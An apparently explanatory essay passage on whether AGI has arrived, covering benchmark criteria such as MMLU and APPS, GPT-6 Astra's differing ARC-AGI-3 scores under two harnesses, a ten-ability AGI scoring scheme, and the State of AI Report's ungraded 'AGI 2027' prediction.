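- *MMLU:* partly met. OpenAI's o1 exceeded the required 90% average in 2024. The 75% minimum in every subject is harder to judge, because the test itself has mistakes. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a system can lose marks for knowing the right answer.
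- *90% of interview-level APPS problems at the first attempt:* probably within reach. Models now solve much harder programming problems, but developers mostly report newer tests.

In each question, AI has met or nearly met the two conditions that resemble written exams. It has not met the Turing test or the task that requires acting in a physical or simulated world. Part of this gap reflects what AI can't yet do, and part exists only because nobody has run the test. The question's author and two experts could settle the harder question by vote, without a full demonstration, but they would still have to believe that one system could build the car.

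### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

The dispute intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. On the same day ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of reasoning, published its results on ARC-AGI-3. This test puts a system in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but in March the best AI model had scored about 0.5%.

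ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long game. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare companies and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

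Astra's buyers can use OpenAI's memory features, so the 99.9% score shows what the whole product can do. But the other models in the comparison didn't have those features, so the 62.7% score is a better measure of Astra's lead over them. The 37-point gap shows how much a system's performance depends on how well it manages memory, and Patel had described this kind of weakness in 2025. Neither score settles whether Astra is AGI, because a system could play short games perfectly and still be unable to hold a job.

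The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* headlined an article "AGI has arrived" and reported that Marcus disagreed. He had already helped to write *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which sets a stricter test. It defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. The paper divides thinking into ten abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, and scores each out of ten. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but no points for storing new long-term memories.

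Scoring each ability separately shows where a system is weak, which a single yes or no can't do. But the total can overstate how close a system is to doing a person's job. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would forget everything it learned at work. The total also depends on the choice to give every ability equal weight.

Under most of the definitions forecasters use, AGI had not arrived by late 2026. AI still failed most tests of messy office work and needed help with most of OpenAI's longer research tasks, so it fell short of HLMI and of AGI as LEAP defines it, and probably as OpenAI defines it too. People who say that AGI is here usually rely on a lower standard, such as holding a conversation like a person's or passing exams in many subjects. These abilities could reasonably be called general intelligence, but most AGI forecasts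 are not about them.

### "AGI 2027"

Each autumn, the State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions for the next 12 months and publicly grades the previous set. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 of the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024 as right and 8 as partly right. Of the ten from 2025, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The report describes the predicted events as mostly unlikely, so a hit rate near half is better than it looks, since someone could score higher by predicting every year that nothing unusual will happen.

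The grading still needs judgement. One of the two predictions graded correct was that a Chinese company would lead a major ranking. State of AI Report (2026) counted it because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place in one web development ranking, but noted that this was not a lasting lead over all models.

The edition of 8 October 2026 makes nine predictions, and the last is just "AGI 2027". Jason Lee's Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) points out that this prediction has no definition and no calculation, only the explanation that AI is moving very fast. Lee compares it with a failed prediction from the year before, that AI agents would account for more than 5% of large retailers' online sales. Agents did buy things, but less than that, and because the prediction included a number, readers learned that the change was real but still small. Readers won't learn anything similar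 from "AGI 2027", because at the end of that year one person can say that AGI has arrived and another that it is far away.

Lee also gives the best defence of leaving the definition out, which is that choosing one largely decides the answer, so omitting it might be more honest than pretending that people agree. This would justify publishing several dates for several definitions, but not one date with no definition. "AGI 2027" had already come true under the loosest definitions when Benaich published it, but it would be an extremely bold forecast under LEAP's. Under that definition, the median expert gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.
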